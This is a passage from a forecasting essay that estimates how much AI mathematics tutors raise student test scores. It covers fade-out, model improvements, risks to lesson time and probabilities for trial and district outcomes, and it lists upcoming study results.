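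The Italian pupils who had online human tutors in 2020 were still ahead on a national test more than a year later, which is some reason for optimism. But they had received intensive individual help, so their results may not be a good guide to how long gains from ordinary practice last. A cautious assumption is that half the gain remains after a year, with a range from a fifth to all of it. The district's gain of 0.0225 SD would then be about 0.011 SD a year after the program ended.

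If the district kept the tutor, gains could build up. Take a student who starts grade 6 in the first year of the program and stays in it through grade 8. With half of each year's gain surviving to the next, the total at the end of grade 8 would be

0.0225 × 0.25 + 0.045 × 0.5 + 0.045 = 0.073 SD.

This may be too generous, because Tennessee students in their second year with the program seemed to gain less than newcomers. Fade-out doesn't affect the answers to the specimen questions, which depend on tests taken at the end of the program or of its first full year.

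### What newer tutors could improve

By the time a trial's results come out, the product it tested is old. The Tennessee trial's results came almost two years after it started, so an optimist can fairly say that the estimates in the table describe past products.

More encouragingly, the British mathematics platform Eedi reports that pupils using it finished a two-year randomized trial 0.30 SD ahead of the others, even though most comparison schools already had another mathematics program. The reported p-value of 0.004 implies a 95 percent range of roughly 0.10 to 0.50 SD. This is the company's own account, and because it covers the whole platform, it doesn't show what an AI tutor adds. But it suggests that well-designed software can achieve several times the effect forecast here if schools keep using it.

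To see how a better model would change the forecast, suppose for illustration that 0.0047 SD of Tennessee's gain per hour came from the exercises and the other 0.0025 SD from talking to Khanmigo. A new model that made every conversation twice as useful would raise the gain per hour from 0.0072 to 0.0097 SD, adding about 0.012 SD over 5 hours. Doubling the hours with the old model would add 0.036 SD.

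Better models therefore mainly improve g, and only through the part of each hour that students spend in conversation. Reply quality may not be the main obstacle. Teaching mathematics with AI is fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition, according to Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*. In Eedi's first trial, the human tutors who checked the AI's messages approved about three quarters of them without changes.

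A proactive tutor could make a larger difference because it increases the number of conversations. Eedi's tutor, for example, opens a chat after a wrong answer. Each wrong answer in its question bank corresponds to a particular misconception, so the tutor starts with a good idea of what the student has misunderstood. Speech might also lead students to use a tutor more, though Oreopoulos and Low consider that an open question. The National Student Support Accelerator's *Five Years of Tutoring Research* describes the effects of AI tutors with human support as modest so far, and engagement as the likely limit.

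A forecaster should look for different evidence for g and h. To show a higher g, researchers would have to randomly assign students to the new tutor, give all students the same exercises and the same time, and test everyone without AI. The useful evidence for h is average use across all students in the fifth or sixth month. Better model scores on mathematics benchmarks can't replace either kind of evidence.

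Early evidence from one trial suggests that students' use of AI tutoring can improve with time. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that the share of students' queries aimed at building skills rose from 68 percent in the first week to 90 percent in the last. However, those students were in supervised lessons, and the trial lasted only eight weeks.

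Comparison students will also have newer models, at home if not at school, so progress in AI won't necessarily widen the gap a trial measures. For these reasons, the central estimate of g can stay at 0.006 SD per hour. The upper limit of 0.012 already allows for tutors that teach twice as much.

### How the program could do harm

The usual worry is that students let the AI do their thinking. The March review by Stanford SCALE found that AI tools can reduce students' mental effort at the expense of deeper thinking, although limiting the tutor to hints seemed to prevent most of the harm in the Turkish experiment. More evidence is coming. The Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers' lesson planning time by a quarter* mentions a £2.5 million fund for research on how generative AI affects learning, including this kind of offloading.

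The formula leaves out two other risks. One is that students, even those who hardly use the tutor, might take an official AI tutor as permission to use any chatbot for homework, as some may have done at the University of Maryland. If the program led an extra tenth of students to do this, and each of them lost 0.10 SD, the district's average would fall by 0.01 SD, nearly half of the expected gain.

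The timetable is the more serious risk. The imaginary district schedules 54 hours of sessions but holds about 33 for a typical student, who uses the program for only 5 of them in the first year. If the sessions replaced ordinary mathematics lessons, the student would miss 33 hours of those lessons. If the lessons taught 0.001 SD an hour more than the support period does, the student would lose 0.033 SD, which is more than the whole forecast gain. The use of an existing support period is therefore one of the forecast's most important assumptions, and a district that can't use one should expect an effect near zero or below.

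With a support period available, a reasonable estimate is that the true effect has about a 10 percent chance of being harmful in a well-run trial and a slightly higher chance in a district rollout.

### Probabilities for the trial and district questions

The probabilities below illustrate the method and assume that none of the questions becomes void. Another forecaster could defend numbers 10 or 15 points higher or lower.

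Question 1 asks whether the largest qualifying trial will find an effect of at least 0.05 SD. Researchers help to run such trials, so s is 1, and 7.5 hours is a fair guess for use, halfway between a new program and an established one. The expected effect is 7.5 × 0.006 = 0.045 SD. If hours and gain per hour are each uncertain by about half, the true effect has an uncertainty of about 0.035 SD. Chance error in the trial adds another 0.03 SD, so the total is

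√(0.035² + 0.03²) = 0.046 SD.

The probability that the trial's estimate reaches 0.05 SD is then

1 − Φ((0.05 − 0.045) / 0.046) = 46 percent.

Question 2 is whether students in a district that gives an AI tutor to whole grades will gain at least 0.05 SD relative to similar students elsewhere in the first full year. The expected effect is 0.0225 SD, with an uncertainty of about 0.02 SD. Comparing districts without random assignment is less accurate than running a trial, and a plausible error for such a comparison is 0.04 SD. The same calculation gives a 27 percent chance that the measured gain will reach 0.05 SD.

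Most of that 27 percent comes from error in the comparison, since the true effect has only about an 8 percent chance of reaching 0.05 SD. If the question resolves yes, a forecaster should suspect that the district had a good year for other reasons, and look for a second evaluation before concluding that the rollout worked.

### Results still to come

Four sets of results could soon change these numbers. For each possible outcome, the table gives a new gain per hour and recalculates the answers to both questions. The new gains are judgements about how much weight each result should get.

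| Result | New gain per hour | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.006 SD | 46% | 27% |
| Tennessee state test, second year: about 0.08 SD | 0.007 SD | 52% | 30% |
| Tennessee state test, second year: about zero | 0.004 SD | 33% | 22% |
| Eedi's AI tutor beats fixed content by 0.10 SD | 0.0075 SD | 55% | 31% |
| Eedi's AI tutor does no better than fixed content | 0.0055 SD | 42% | 26% |
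| Google trial in a rich country: 0.15 SD | 0.008 SD | 59% | 33% |
| Google trial in a rich country: about zero | 0.005 SD | 39% | 24% |
| Most Accelerate evaluations: about 0.10 SD | 0.0065 SD | 49% | 28% |
| Most Accelerate evaluations: about zero | 0.005 SD | 39% | 24% |

These changes shouldn't simply be added together, because the results overlap in what they reveal.

As of early December 2026, the latest version of the Tennessee paper is from August and doesn't include state test results. Oreopoulos and Low registered the state test in advance as a main outcome alongside the NWEA test. Khan Academy uses NWEA scores to choose each student's exercises, so students may have practised the skills that the NWEA test measures. The state test has no such link to the exercises. A state test result near zero would suggest that the gains were narrow. It should change the forecast more than a good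 result, which would mostly confirm what the forecast already assumes.

We should learn the most about the effect of conversation from Eedi's second trial. Eedi's *Launched* describes 1,525 students in ten British secondary schools, who get 12 weeks of teaching and take an independent test, STAR Maths. When students answer a question wrongly, one group gets fixed explanations and practice, and another talks with a human tutor. The other two groups talk with an AI tutor, and in one of these groups the tutor also has the student's history. Because all four groups use the same platform, the trial can separate the effect of conversation from that of the exercises, which no published trial of a term or longer has done. However, human tutors check every AI message, so the result may overstate how well an AI would do alone.

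Eedi promised results for summer 2026, but they don't appear to be public yet. A delay of a few months is normal and is little evidence of a bad result. If the trial finds no difference between the two AI groups, a small one could still exist. Eedi's *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), the trial's registration, lists a planned sample of 1,200 students and a 58.6 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.1 SD. Someone who thought a difference of 0.1 SD and no difference equally likely should lower the probability of a difference from 50 to about 30 percent after a null result. The chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 SD was 99.2 percent, so a null result would practically rule out a difference that large.

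A longer American trial of Eedi's tutor began in September 2026 and runs until June 2027. Its registration, *Bridging the Gap*, describes a tutor that opens a dialogue after a wrong answer, with a live human tutor available on request. The trial appears to be the year-long evaluation in two districts announced in Eedi's *Announcing the first US RCT of our constrained AI Tutor with Accelerate* (2026). If it assigns at least 2,000 students, it could settle Question 1, though people might argue about whether a product that offers human tutors counts as an AI tutor.

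Google had further trials under way in June, and Ghahramani promised to publish each one as it finished but gave no dates. Their effect on the forecast will depend as much on the country as on the result. Another gain of 0.25 SD in a low-income country would greatly strengthen the Sierra Leone finding, but would raise the forecast for Question 1 by only 2 or 3 points. A trial in a rich country would be far more informative.

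Accelerate said in September that it would publish a summary of every evaluation over the following months, whatever the findings. It doesn't seem to have published any yet. Goblins is one of its tools, so the middle school study that Barshay described in November may be the first of these evaluations to become public. Hidden differences between users and non-users usually make the product look better than it is, so disappointing results should change a forecast more than encouraging ones.

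None of these results changes the probability for Question 2 by more than about 6 points. The district's own records could change it much more, and much sooner. It would rise from 27 to 46 percent if the winter logs showed students on course for 10 hours of use, and fall to 18 percent if they showed students on course for 2 hours.
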